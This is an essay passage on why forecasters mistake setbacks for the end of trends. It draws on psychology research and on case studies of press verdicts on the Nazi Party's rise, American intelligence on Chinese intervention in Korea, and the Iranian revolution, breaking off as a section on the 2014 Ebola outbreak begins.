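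In 2020 the coronavirus pandemic let researchers test how well people predict real exponential growth. For *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19* (2021), Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar recruited people from 43 countries through an online platform. Participants saw three weekly case counts from an unnamed foreign country and predicted the next two, with a bonus for answers within 5% of the truth. Their predictions curved upwards much less than the real figures. The bias was smaller when they saw numbers instead of a graph, which agrees with the results from the 1970s.

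The choice of countries probably exaggerated the bias. The counts came from Germany, France, Spain and the United States, four countries that the virus had hit hard by 21 March 2020. Participants could not know that growth had continued there, and a more cautious prediction might have been right for a country picked at random.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, avoided this problem by asking about the past. In March 2020 they asked Americans to guess the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Doubts about whether growth would continue cannot explain the error, because the five days were already over, but some participants may not have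 followed the news closely.

In another of their studies, Lammers and colleagues told all participants the current number of infections and that it was doubling every three days. Some estimated the total 15 days ahead directly, while others worked towards it in three-day steps. Working in steps raised the final estimate by 173%. At least part of the bias therefore comes from failing to work out repeated doubling, rather than from expecting growth to slow.

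How people hear about growth matters too. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, some participants learnt the daily growth rate of an epidemic and others its doubling time:

| How participants heard about growth | Share who showed the bias | Median estimate | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Doubling every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
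| Doubling every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |

Describing growth in doubling times made the bias less common, and when growth was slow the median estimate was even slightly too high. A spreadsheet removes the arithmetic error. Exponential growth bias therefore explains the public's guesses better than it explains official forecasts, which usually come from models.

### Good news and bad news

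A setback is good news to people who fear the trend. If people accept good news more readily than bad, they will be too quick to believe that a setback has ended a trend they fear, but slow to believe it has ended one they like.

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) reported an imbalance in how people respond to good and bad news in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*. They asked 19 volunteers how likely they were to suffer each of 80 misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease or a robbery. After each answer, the volunteers saw the average risk for people like them, and later they estimated their own risk again. They moved their estimates further towards the average when it was lower than their first estimate, which counted as good news, than when it was higher.

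Shah, Harris and colleagues argue in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that this result is a statistical artefact. Sharot's method classifies news as good or bad by comparing the average risk with the person's estimate of their own risk, but people can have good reasons to think their risk is unusual. Suppose a woman believes that the average risk of a disease is 30%. Nobody in her family has had it, so she correctly puts her own odds at half the average odds, which gives her a risk of about 18%. She then learns that the average risk is really 20%. This is good news, and she should lower her own estimate to about 11%. But because 20% is higher than 18%, the method counts it as bad news and records that she moved in the wrong direction.

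The opposite mistake can happen to people with above-average risk, but the two mistakes don't necessarily cancel out. If a small group carries much of the risk of a misfortune, most people are right to think their own risk is below average. Rational people can then appear to resist bad news. Shah and colleagues reproduced this imbalance with simulated rational agents. They also ran five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating once they applied other methods of analysis, though they warned that each of those methods had weaknesses too.

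Garrett and Sharot replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017), reporting that the effect held in three further tests. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) then found the same imbalance for neutral life events, where optimism cannot be the cause because neither direction is good news. Coutts (2019), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, found that people updated no differently when the news affected their self-image or their money than when it was neutral. The dispute continues, but the evidence for a general preference for good news now looks weak.

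In their third experiment, Harvey and Reimers found that participants made slightly higher forecasts when the graph was labelled as a company's profits than when it was labelled as its losses. The average difference was about 2.5 pixels, on a graph whose line covered 300 pixels. This could be optimism, but participants may also have expected managers to act against rising losses.

### Near misses and false alarms

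In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied how people react to near misses, which are events that could have ended in disaster but didn't. Participants rated the manager of a space mission much better when luck had prevented a failure than when the mission had failed, although the manager's decisions were the same in every version of the story. In another task, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who learnt that earlier rovers had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to take the risk, although the instructions stated the chance of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the same probability felt less dangerous to these participants.

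When the probability of a danger is unknown, surviving it is some evidence that the probability is lower than previously thought. Suppose a flood barrier is equally likely to be good, failing in 10% of storms, or poor, failing in 40%. The chance that it fails in a storm is 25%. After it survives one storm, the probability that it is good rises to 60% by Bayes' rule, and the chance that it fails in the next storm falls to 22%. One escape therefore justifies only a little more confidence, and residents who decide that the barrier is safe have overreacted.

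The lesson people draw from a near miss depends on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How near-miss events amplify or attenuate risky decision making*, distinguish a disaster that did not occur from one that almost happened. In the flood example, residents could say that the barrier held or that it almost failed. In their experiments on hazards such as hurricanes, people who saw only that they had escaped harm took fewer precautions. Signs of how close the damage had come removed or reversed this effect. Similarly, people may worry less about a threatening movement after its defeat if they see the defeat as proof that their institutions work, and more if they notice how close the movement came to winning. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments dealt mainly with physical hazards.

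Setbacks can also discredit the people who warned about a trend. In the "cry wolf" effect, a false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next warning. In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks and then cancelled the threat. When he repeated the threat, they showed weaker physical signs of fear.

Evidence from real warnings is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False alarms, tornado warnings, and tornado casualties*, analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and estimated that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. However, Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying wolf*, found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether residents of North and South Carolina obeyed hurricane evacuation orders.

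In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a similar conclusion about tornadoes from surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether its residents said they took shelter, and residents believed warnings were more accurate than they were. The surveys rely on self-reports, and the casualty figures cannot show that disbelief caused the extra deaths. False alarms may well reduce trust, but people don't automatically ignore the next warning.

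In *The cry wolf effect and weather-related decision making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Advice with many false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing false alarms slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved decisions more. A night without ice is also weaker evidence against a warning that gives a 30% chance than against one that simply predicts ice.

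### How experts defend failed forecasts

When a trend resumes, the people who declared it over can learn from their mistake. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how political experts respond when their forecasts fail. He collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. In some cases he also asked them in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. The ratio of these two answers is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, so Tetlock could calculate how far each expert should change their mind. Experts whose forecasts had succeeded became more confident, roughly as they should, but those whose forecasts had failed changed their minds much less than their own earlier answers implied.

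Some experts whose forecasts had failed said that they were wrong only about the timing and that what they predicted would still happen. Others argued that they had almost been right. For instance, experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Others blamed an outside shock that nobody could have foreseen, or said that overestimating a threat was a better mistake than underestimating it. Experts used such defences much more after a failed forecast than after a successful one. This tendency was strongest among those who explained the world through one big idea.

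Any of these defences can be true. A forecaster who gave an event a 20% chance hasn't made a mistake just because it happened, and growth that has a real ceiling may reach it later than expected. Believers in a trend can use the timing defence as easily as doubters can. If a trend doesn't end when a doubter predicted, the doubter can say the end is still coming, and a believer can say the same about a recovery. To make the claim testable, the forecaster has to give a new date and say what result by then would count against it.

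### Reactions to setbacks and general flattening

On their own, trend damping and exponential growth bias would make forecasts too low after good years as well as bad ones, and the error from exponential growth bias would be largest when growth was fastest. They can produce a long run of errors in the same direction, but they do not explain why a forecaster would become more pessimistic after a setback.

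People who give too much weight to the latest value and underestimate noise should cut their forecasts sharply after a bad result, whether they like the trend or fear it. The research on near misses predicts false reassurance only when people fear the trend and see the setback as proof of safety. Unequal updating would have a similar effect if it is real. Tetlock's defences apply once the trend has resumed. They can explain why a forecaster learns little from the first dismissal and makes the same mistake at the next setback, but not why the first dismissal happened.

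None of these experiments interrupted a growing series several times and recorded the same people's forecasts before and after each interruption. Forecasts that institutions revise every year are a more direct test because they show how the same institution responded to successive setbacks.

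## The Nazi Party's setbacks, 1923 to 1933

Newspapers covered the Nazi Party throughout the decade, so their archives show what the same observers wrote after each defeat. The party failed at a coup, fell to a very small share of the vote, recovered, and then lost two million votes in November 1932. Less than three months later, its leader, Adolf Hitler, became head of the German government.

### The votes

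Germany's official statistical yearbook for 1933 contains a table, *Die Wahlen zum Deutschen Reichstag von 1919 bis 1933*, of the votes and seats each party won in elections to the Reichstag, the national parliament. The percentages below come from *Reichstagswahlergebnisse und Mandate in der Weimarer Republik*, a summary by the Deutscher Bundestag, today's German parliament. The exception is the Nazi Party's 37.3% in July 1932, which is calculated from the yearbook's votes. The summary gives 37.4%.

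| Election | Votes (millions) | Share of valid votes | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1924 (joint list) | 1.92 | 6.5% | 32 of 472 |
| December 1924 (joint list) | 0.91 | 3.0% | 14 of 493 |
| May 1928 | 0.81 | 2.6% | 12 of 491 |
| September 1930 | 6.41 | 18.3% | 107 of 577 |
| July 1932 | 13.75 | 37.3% | 230 of 608 |
| November 1932 | 11.74 | 33.1% | 196 of 584 |
| March 1933 (Hitler in office) | 17.28 | 43.9% | 288 of 647 |

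The first two rows overstate the party's own support. According to *Dokumentation der Wahlergebnisse*, the Nazi Party ran jointly with another far-right party, the Deutsch-Völkische Freiheitspartei, in both 1924 elections. It first ran alone in 1928, so the drop from 3.0% to 2.6% may not have been a real loss of support.

The party's vote grew 17-fold between 1928 and July 1932, but its growth slowed. The vote doubled about every nine months up to September 1930, and about every 20 months after that. Some slowing was unavoidable, because a party with 18% of the vote cannot grow eightfold again.

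By the March 1933 election, the Nazis were using the government's power to repress and intimidate their opponents, and the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wahlen in der Weimarer Republik* calls the vote only partly democratic. The result therefore doesn't show what would have happened in a free election.

### The failed coup and the 1928 election

In November 1923 Hitler tried to overthrow the republic from Munich. The coup failed and he went to prison. On 1 April 1924 the satirical magazine Simplicissimus printed an April Fool's cartoon of him entering Berlin in triumph through the Brandenburg Gate. In January 1928 the same magazine joked that the party would keep splitting until only Hitler was left.

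Calvin University's *Hitler in Caricature* reproduces both jokes from a 1933 book by Hitler's friend Ernst Hanfstaengl. The book's captions contrast each cartoon with what had happened since. Hanfstaengl had good reason to pick cartoons that looked foolish in hindsight, so they are poor evidence of what most people expected.

Anyone who wrote the Nazi Party off after the 1928 election had good reason to, because its vote had fallen and there was no rising trend to dismiss. *A treinta días del poder* (Turner, 2026), the Spanish edition of Turner's book on Hitler's last month before taking office, explains that the failed 1923 coup made the party notorious and helped it into the Reichstag in 1924, but that the party lost importance as the economy recovered. Its rise came with the Great Depression, which a forecaster in 1928 would have had to foresee. The coup and the 1928 result make the party's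 later success more dramatic, but they came too early to show that forecasters repeatedly dismissed a trend.

### The presidential election and Hindenburg's refusal

At the start of 1932, more than one in three German wage earners was out of work. Hitler ran for president against Paul von Hindenburg, the elderly incumbent and wartime field marshal. In the first round, on 13 March, Hitler won 30% of the vote and Hindenburg 49.6%, just short of a majority.

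*Unrecognized Potential* (Blunt, 2015), a study of how three American newspapers covered Hitler, found that most articles after the first round of Germany's 1932 presidential election described his result as a sign of weakness. A Washington Post editorial, for example, argued that the republic's enemies were weaker than their boasts had suggested. Hindenburg won the run-off on 10 April with 53%, but Hitler's vote rose from about 11.3 million to 13.4 million.

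Some observers noticed that the Nazis were gaining strength despite the defeat. Rabie's *Media Coverage of Hitler*, a student paper on the American press, cites a Time magazine article of 18 April headlined "Hitler Stopped?". The article's writer thought that Hindenburg's victory had obscured the rise of fascism, and that the fascists would eventually control Germany.

In July the Nazis became the largest party in the Reichstag, and Hitler demanded to be chancellor, the head of the government. The chancellor at the time, the conservative aristocrat Franz von Papen, offered him the post of deputy, but Hitler declined. Hindenburg refused to appoint Hitler chancellor on 13 August and again on 25 November.

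Some German Jews felt relieved after each refusal, according to an editorial in the Jewish newspaper Jüdische Rundschau, excerpted in Brief History's *31st January 1933*. The editorial criticised them for clinging to isolated events and missing the larger picture. Their relief resembles the false reassurance that psychologists have found after near misses. The editorial also claimed that the newspaper had not shared this relief, but it was published only after Hitler took office, when that claim was easy to make.

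### Losses, debts and a resignation

In the November 1932 election, the party lost two million votes and 34 seats. Fewer people voted than in July, which would have reduced the party's vote by about half a million even if its share had stayed the same. The other three quarters of the loss came from a fall in its share. The historian Martin Broszat writes that the lost voters went mainly to the conservative German National People's Party and to the Communists.

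On 17 December the American magazine *The Literary Digest* ran an article titled "Hitler's Shattered Dream of Dictatorship". It opened by claiming that Hitler's hope of becoming dictator by legal means had reportedly been "dissipated forever" (quoted in Franson 2011, *Hitler's Shattered Dream, 1932*). The article called the November result the party's first setback at the polls since it had become famous two years earlier. People looking back see that result as the latest in a long series of defeats.

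By then the party was in serious trouble. Broszat describes heavy losses in local elections in Thuringia on 4 December, members returning their party cards, and dire finances. On 8 December Gregor Strasser, the party's second most powerful man and its best organiser, resigned from all his posts because Hitler would accept nothing less than the chancellorship.

General Kurt von Schleicher, who had just replaced Papen as chancellor, had been trying to bring Strasser into his cabinet. According to McDonough's *1933*, Schleicher hoped this would split the party. But Strasser did nothing to organise a revolt, and Hitler quickly redistributed Strasser's powers.

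On New Year's Day 1933, the Social Democrats' newspaper, Vorwärts, ran an article headlined "Hitler's Rise and Fall". It suggested that the Nazi Party's popularity had peaked in July 1932. A writer in the Berliner Tageblatt imagined telling his grandchildren about the man everybody had once talked about: "what was his name: Adalbert Hitler. Later? He's vanished!"

Turner gives three more examples from the New Year press. The Frankfurter Zeitung's editorial declared that the republic had repelled the Nazi assault, and a journalist at the Vossische Zeitung announced that the republic had been rescued. An editorial in the Kölnische Volkszeitung, a Catholic newspaper, recalled that the paper had predicted a year earlier that Hitler would never reach power. It said the prediction had seemed bold then, but now everybody agreed with it.

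Rabie quotes a similar verdict from The Wall Street Journal of 4 January, which took Hitler's repeated failure to gain power as a sign that "his day has passed". But these failures were not independent of each other, because Hindenburg had turned Hitler down both times he sought the chancellorship. Hindenburg could still change his mind.

### People who took the rise seriously

In March 1932 The Christian Science Monitor ran a four-part series on the Nazis by W. Horsfall Carter. He thought that only the Bolshevik leaders matched the Nazis' capacity for organisation, and he predicted that the party's growth would be "epoch-making". One headline linked the rise and fall of Hitler's power to the state of the economy. This was more useful than extrapolating from past results, because it indicated what might end the party's growth. Blunt found that the series' themes almost disappeared from the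 coverage after Hindenburg's re-election.

Three weeks before the July election, The New York Times' *The National Socialists Campaign for a "Third Reich"* (1932) reported a growing possibility that the party would win control of the Reichstag. But it also said the Nazis' attitudes were becoming less alarming as they came closer to governing. The article took the party's rise seriously but underestimated how the Nazis would use power.

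### Did the same people repeat the mistake?

Most of the famous verdicts on the Nazi Party come from different people, each of whom was wrong once. The New York Times is the best candidate for having dismissed the party repeatedly, because Blunt's study includes several of its verdicts from 1931 and 1932, many by one correspondent, Frederick Birchall.

| Date | Source | Verdict | What happened next |
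|---|---|---|---|
| April 1931 | Unsigned editorial | Hitler's tide was ebbing | Gains in state elections that autumn |
| 14 March 1932 | Birchall | The result was a first step towards the party's elimination as a powerful force | Two million more votes in April |
| 1 August 1932 | Birchall | The party's progress was slowing and possibly near its peak | Two million fewer votes in November |
| 6 November 1932 | Birchall | The party might lose 30 to 50 seats | It lost 34 |
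| 7 November 1932 | Birchall | The party was at last in retreat | Thuringia losses, then partial recovery in the state of Lippe |
| 8 November 1932 | Unsigned editorial | The threat of sole control by Hitler was over | Chancellor 12 weeks later |

The first of the four conditions for serial dismissal is that somebody defined the trend before judging the forecasts. Votes are a clear and official measure, but the newspaper's writers did not say how fast they expected the party to grow. The party had only two periods of growth, at very different speeds, so a rate chosen afterwards would be arbitrary.

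The Times does meet the condition about dated forecasts from the same source, because Birchall announced or anticipated the party's decline in March, August and November 1932. He gave disappointing results as his reason, at least in March and November. Shortly before the August forecast, the party had more than doubled its seats, so that result was a setback only compared with the majority it had failed to win.

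The case fails mainly because the forecasting errors don't all go in the same direction. Birchall badly underrated the party in March, but four days before the July election his report carried a headline that correctly predicted heavy gains for the right. In August he warned that the party might be near its peak, which also looks right because its vote fell at the next election. He sensibly based this warning on the party's July vote, which was only slightly higher than Hitler's in April. The range of seat losses he reported in November included the actual figure.

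The newspaper clearly underestimated the party's electoral support twice, in April 1931 and March 1932. An unsigned editorial and a correspondent's report are also weak evidence that the same person repeated a mistake.

At the beginning of both 1932 and 1933, the Kölnische Volkszeitung forecast that Hitler would not gain power, but it made no forecast about votes. The 1932 forecast came before the Nazi defeats of that year, which suggests that the newspaper's belief that Hitler would fail did not depend on them.

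The Wall Street Journal changed its position after the Nazis won nearly 40% of the vote in Lippe, reporting in an article on 17 January 1933 that Hitler's power was not declining after all. This too was a strong conclusion from little evidence. Lippe was tiny, and the party did worse there than in July despite sending its entire leadership to campaign.

Blunt found that writers at all three newspapers she studied took Hitler more seriously when the German government looked unstable and less seriously when it seemed secure. They may have given too much weight to the latest news, both when it favored Hitler and when it didn't. Blunt classified how articles presented Hitler but did not score forecasts, so her study cannot show how often the newspapers were wrong.

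### How Hitler came to power while his vote was down

The constitution let the president appoint the chancellor and issue laws by emergency decree. From 1930 Hindenburg used these powers to support governments that had no majority in the Reichstag. The Reichstag could still bring down a government with a vote of no confidence, so chancellors looked for parties that would at least tolerate them. To become chancellor, Hitler needed Hindenburg's consent more than additional votes.

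On 4 January 1933 Papen met Hitler secretly at a banker's house in Cologne. Broszat concludes that Papen wanted to topple Schleicher, who had helped force him out of office. Papen told Hitler that Schleicher had lost President Hindenburg's favour, and suggested that he and Hitler could lead a government together. Five days later Hindenburg agreed that Papen should stay in touch with Hitler, but expected Papen to lead any new cabinet.

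On 18 January Papen still thought he could not persuade Hindenburg to accept Hitler as chancellor. When he first proposed the appointment over the next two days, Hindenburg was still averse to Hitler. But time was short, because the Reichstag was due to meet on 31 January and would probably vote against Schleicher. Papen argued that a cabinet could include enough safeguards to prevent a Nazi dictatorship. Hindenburg appointed Hitler on 30 January, with Papen as vice-chancellor and only a minority of Nazis in the cabinet.

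Historians of these months give good reasons to excuse the press. Turner writes that the hopes of Hitler's opponents at New Year had a real basis, and that his rise to power came close to failing in many ways. According to The New York Review of Books, Timothy Ryback's *Takeover* shows that Hitler's schemes kept failing until the last days of January. The book's publisher, Penguin Random House, says the party was losing members and financial backers and was at risk of splitting. On this reading, observers were right about the party's decline, and a few politicians then made a decision that was very hard to predict.

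Other evidence suggests observers should have been less confident. Even after its losses, the party had far more seats than any other. Together with the Communists it held 296 of the 584 seats, so no majority could form without one of them. According to the Bundestag's account of the elections, the November losses did little to undo the political upheaval of July.

Broszat also shows that the party's decline may have helped Hitler. A growing minority of bankers and industrialists wanted the Nazis to lead the government, partly because they feared that the party's remaining voters would switch to the Communists. Papen reported to Hindenburg that Hitler had dropped his demand for total power, which made a coalition easier to accept.

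The size of the vote therefore mattered more than its direction. A trend and the outcome people fear from it require separate forecasts:

chance of office = (chance that votes rise × chance of office if they do) + (chance that they don't rise × chance of office if they don't)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer in November 1932 sees a 20% chance that the Nazi vote will rise again. The observer gives Hitler a 50% chance of becoming chancellor if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't, which makes 26% overall. If the observer then becomes certain that the vote has peaked, Hitler's chance falls only to 20%. People who said in November that the vote had peaked may have been right, but it didn't follow that the danger was over.

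Many journalists also misjudged what Hitler would do as chancellor. On 31 January The New York Times reported that the composition of the cabinet left him no room for dictatorial ambitions. An editorial in the paper on 19 February suggested that Germany's leaders had appointed him to show the public how useless he was. In March the Reichstag gave his cabinet the power to make laws without parliament for four years.

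## Lulls taken for endings in Korea, Iran and West Africa

Germany published exact election results, so observers knew how many votes the Nazis had lost even if they misjudged what would follow. Intelligence services and health agencies often have much poorer information. In Korea in 1950, Iran in 1978 and West Africa in 2014, a threat seemed to fade for several weeks, and many observers, unaware of some of the activity, concluded that the danger was passing.

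### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. United Nations forces, mostly American and South Korean, pushed the invaders back and in October crossed the 38th parallel, which had divided the two countries. The UN commander, General Douglas MacArthur, wanted to advance to the Yalu River, North Korea's border with China. His intelligence staff at Far East Command in Tokyo and the agencies in Washington had to judge whether China would enter the war.

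American officials received a series of warnings that China might intervene in the Korean War (Ovodenko 2007). On 3 October 1950, India's ambassador to China passed on a message from the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that China would intervene if American forces entered North Korea. American forces went in, and nothing seemed to happen. American analysts then became considerably more confident that China would stay out (Cohen 1988, *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*). On 12 October the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told the White House that it saw "no convincing indication" of a coming intervention, according to the Los Angeles news site LAist. Large Chinese units began to cross the Yalu River into North Korea a day or two later.

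The Chinese attacked on 25 October and destroyed several South Korean regiments. At first the American Eighth Army thought its few Chinese prisoners were replacements serving in North Korean units. It took the threat more seriously after the Chinese nearly wiped out an American battalion on 1–2 November. Far East Command now described Chinese intervention as a "serious proximate threat" and warned that China could quickly commit 29 of its 44 divisions along the Yalu. Then, in the first week of November, the Chinese suddenly broke off their attack.

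Cohen finds that the lull encouraged American commanders to think the enemy was beaten and had decided to retreat. By late November Far East Command expected to meet nine to 12 Chinese divisions, or 70,000 to 100,000 men, on the way to the Yalu. It predicted that they would defend stubbornly and then withdraw. In a joint estimate on 24 November, the intelligence agencies in Washington found no definitive sign that China had decided on a large offensive.

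In fact China had 30 divisions in North Korea, about 300,000 men. They struck just after MacArthur began an offensive he intended to be the last of the war. Most histories date the attack to 25 November, but Cohen dates it to the night of 26–27 November. One American division lost a third of its men and nearly all its equipment. Over the next two months, the UN forces retreated about 200 miles and lost Seoul, the South Korean capital.

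Tokyo's analysts had reasons for their optimism besides the quiet. They had studied the defeat of the North Korean army and found that air attacks had cut some divisions' supplies from over 200 tons a day to as little as a tenth of that. Chinese divisions had fewer guns than North Korean ones and no trucks, and Chinese prisoners said they had received less than two weeks' rations before crossing the Yalu. Such an army could be expected to pause once it ran short of supplies. Cohen considers the analysts' faith in air power well founded, but thinks they were mistaken to treat the Chinese army as a larger and poorer version of the North Korean one. The Chinese needed fewer supplies and preferred to slip around a position and attack it at close range by night.

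The Chinese also hid more than two thirds of their force in Korea through strict camouflage and discipline on the march. They had no radios below regiment level, so the Americans had few tactical messages to intercept. China also gave its "volunteers" special unit names, which misled the Americans about how many there were. During and after the first offensive, three more Chinese armies crossed the Yalu River.

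The Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, later wrote that he had deliberately shown weakness to make the enemy arrogant and lure them in. Generals can easily present an awkward pause as a clever plan in their memoirs, but Cohen finds Peng's account more convincing than the theory that the first attack was only a diplomatic warning, because China was already mobilising its population for war.

American analysts could infer very little from the quiet if the Chinese might be preparing a surprise attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that a beaten army stays quiet for three weeks 95% of the time, and an army preparing a surprise attack does so 85% of the time. Three quiet weeks are then only about 1.1 times as likely if the army is beaten, so an analyst who thought both equally likely beforehand should raise the probability of defeat from 50% to about 53%.

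Far East Command had tracked the Chinese build-up in Manchuria, north of the Yalu, far more accurately than the Chinese troops already in Korea. It put China's regular forces in Manchuria at 116,000 in July, 217,000 in early August and at least 415,000 by early November. It also recognised that China could reinforce its troops in Korea quickly. A forecast that combined these facts would have given a very wide range for the number of Chinese soldiers already there. On 25 November the command estimated that number at 70,000. Five days later its estimate was nearly 210,000, still about 90,000 too low.

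Edmund Clubb, who ran the State Department's office for China, concluded after China's first offensive that a large intervention was likely, and he kept arguing this for three weeks, partly because of the war propaganda inside China. On Korea's east coast, villagers told American marines about Chinese movements, and the marines valued these reports more than those from their own patrols. The Eighth Army, in the west, relied mostly on prisoners and averaged only three or four reports a day from aerial photographs.

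How much blame the analysts deserve is still disputed. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose 2001) counted the failure to foresee the Chinese attack as one of the two mistakes. *A Personal Perspective* (Patton 2002) replied in the same CIA journal that the article was unbalanced and unfair even to analysts who had reached the wrong conclusion. Cohen rejects explanations that blame MacArthur or his intelligence chief alone, since officials in both Tokyo and Washington underestimated the danger. Those in Washington thought that a full Chinese attack would mean a world war, which they considered unlikely, while those in Tokyo underrated how well the Chinese could fight.

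### Iran, 1978

Iran's ruler, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, was a close American ally with a large army and a feared secret police. In January 1978 police fired into a crowd in the city of Qom and killed a number of people. Shia Muslims hold a ceremony 40 days after a death, and in the following months these ceremonies led to more protests and deaths. Within 13 months the Shah had fallen, and the cleric Ruhollah Khomeini had returned from exile and taken power.

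The CIA's analysis branch then commissioned a post-mortem of its own work. *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis mid-1977* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979) compared what analysts knew each month with what they wrote. The table follows that account, except for the CIA's August judgement, which comes from Lim's *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*.

| 1978 | Events | American judgement |
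|---|---|---|
| February | Riots in Tabriz, 40 days after the deaths in Qom | The embassy was less worried than its consul in Tabriz |
| Late March and early April | Riots and sabotage in many cities | CIA: no threat to the government's stability |
| Mid-May to late July | Quiet; peaceful ceremonies in June | The CIA's main daily publication did not cover the unrest from mid-June to early August |
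| August | Almost daily disturbances; a cinema fire kills about 400 people | CIA: not even a "prerevolutionary" situation |
| Early September | Mass protests; martial law; troops fire on a crowd in Tehran | Draft joint estimate: little chance of riots getting out of control |
| Mid-September to early October | Relative quiet | State Department draft: the Shah was no longer in immediate danger |
| October and early November | Strikes spread to the oilfields; the Shah appoints a military government | CIA: the Shah had greatly reduced his chances |

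A quiet week between two mourning ceremonies was little evidence that the protests were fading, because the next day when trouble was likely had not yet come. The peaceful ceremonies in June were more informative. The CIA had been concerned about violence around 17 June, but most people marked the day by staying at home, so it was reasonable to become a little less worried then.

The protests had returned by August, so the lull alone cannot explain why the CIA judged that month that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even 'prerevolutionary' situation". During Ramadan, also in August, Major Don Adamick of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, warned that recent deaths might set off another cycle of demonstrations, but he thought the government would probably be able to handle them. In a September report, which Lim also cites, the DIA expected the Shah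 to stay in power for the next ten years.

The lull after martial law had a clearer effect. In mid-September, CIA officers in Iran argued in a report that martial law and freer political debate were moving dissent off the streets, and that much of the sense of crisis had gone. The CIA's daily publication carried a cautious version of this argument on 16 September, and a briefing to a Senate committee repeated it on 27 September.

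Even the State Department's intelligence bureau, which was usually more pessimistic than the CIA, became less alarmed. On 12 September it had called for a paper on the Shah's short-term prospects. According to the draft of 29 September, he no longer seemed in immediate danger but was unlikely to last another 18 to 24 months. Devlin and Jervis think the lull influenced this conclusion. The Shah left Iran in mid-January.

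Jervis, a political scientist who studied how governments misread each other, was the main author of the post-mortem. He and Devlin traced much of the error to a belief, shared by almost everyone in the American government, that the Shah would use force if matters became really serious. The belief was reasonable, since the Shah had the troops and had put down protests in 1963. But it led analysts to infer from the absence of a crackdown that the situation could not be very serious. The embassy made a version of this argument as early as February, when it played down its consul's gloomy report from Tabriz because the government had not yet used all its means of control.

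Bayes' rule shows how strongly such a belief can affect a forecast. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the unrest threatens the regime, and expects the Shah to crack down 90% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. When no crackdown comes, the probability of a serious threat falls from 50% to 10%. If the Shah is in fact hesitant and would crack down on a serious threat only half the time, the probability should fall only to 36%. The analyst's arithmetic is correct, but the wrong assumption about the Shah makes his hesitation look like strong evidence that the threat isn't serious.

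Only the collapse of the regime could clearly disprove the belief, because a ruler who holds back today may still send in the army tomorrow. Devlin and Jervis found the same problem with the analysts' expectation that the opposition would split, since an opposition that stayed united one month could still divide the next. The two beliefs were also hard to reconcile, because a crackdown would probably unite the opposition, while waiting for it to split gave the protests time to grow.

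The Shah showed signs of being reluctant to crack down. In November 1977 he sent thugs to break up an opposition meeting, then restrained his secret police again. He did the same in the spring, and in September his generals had to persuade him to impose martial law. He had promised free elections, and the United States kept urging him to avoid repression. Devlin and Jervis accept that these signs stand out mainly in hindsight, and that none proved he would never use force. But the CIA's analysts wrote no paper on whether he would use it, and none that focused on whether the regime could be overthrown. Some changed their minds only when the oil workers went on strike in October, because soldiers cannot make people produce oil the way they can scatter a crowd.

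American officials also saw little of what happened between protests. Byrne (2019), in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*, notes that Washington had for some time accepted the Shah's demand that American intelligence avoid contact with the opposition. Khomeini's recorded speeches circulated inside Iran, but the analysts did not know what he was saying in them, how many people were listening, or how large his organisation was. When the streets were quiet, they could not tell whether the movement was losing support or preparing for the next protest. They also did not know that the Shah had cancer.

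Byrne argues that the record was mixed, because diplomats in Tehran did send detailed reports on the religious opposition, some of which probably never reached senior officials. Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021) analysed diplomatic cables by computer in *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution* and found that officials reported the protests but did not at first stress how severe the situation was. UPI's *House panel spreads blame for spook goof* (1979) reports that a congressional subcommittee also blamed policymakers, who had shown little interest in the opposition. One analyst told the subcommittee that until recently "you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran".

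A few people did expect the Shah to fall, including Henry Precht, who ran the State Department's Iran desk. They had generally thought for years that the Shah was weak, so they took the protests seriously from the start. Devlin and Jervis do not conclude that these people had read the evidence more carefully, and suspect that some of them had wrongly predicted his downfall before. In an extract from his own book, attached to the post-mortem, Jervis argues that people who are wrong often look stubborn simply because they meet more evidence against their view. Someone who starts with the right view for poor reasons may never meet such evidence.

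### West Africa, 2014

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died from it. On 23 March 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced an outbreak in Guinea, with 49 cases and 29 deaths. Investigators later traced the outbreak to a small child who had died in December, so the virus had been spreading unnoticed for about three months.

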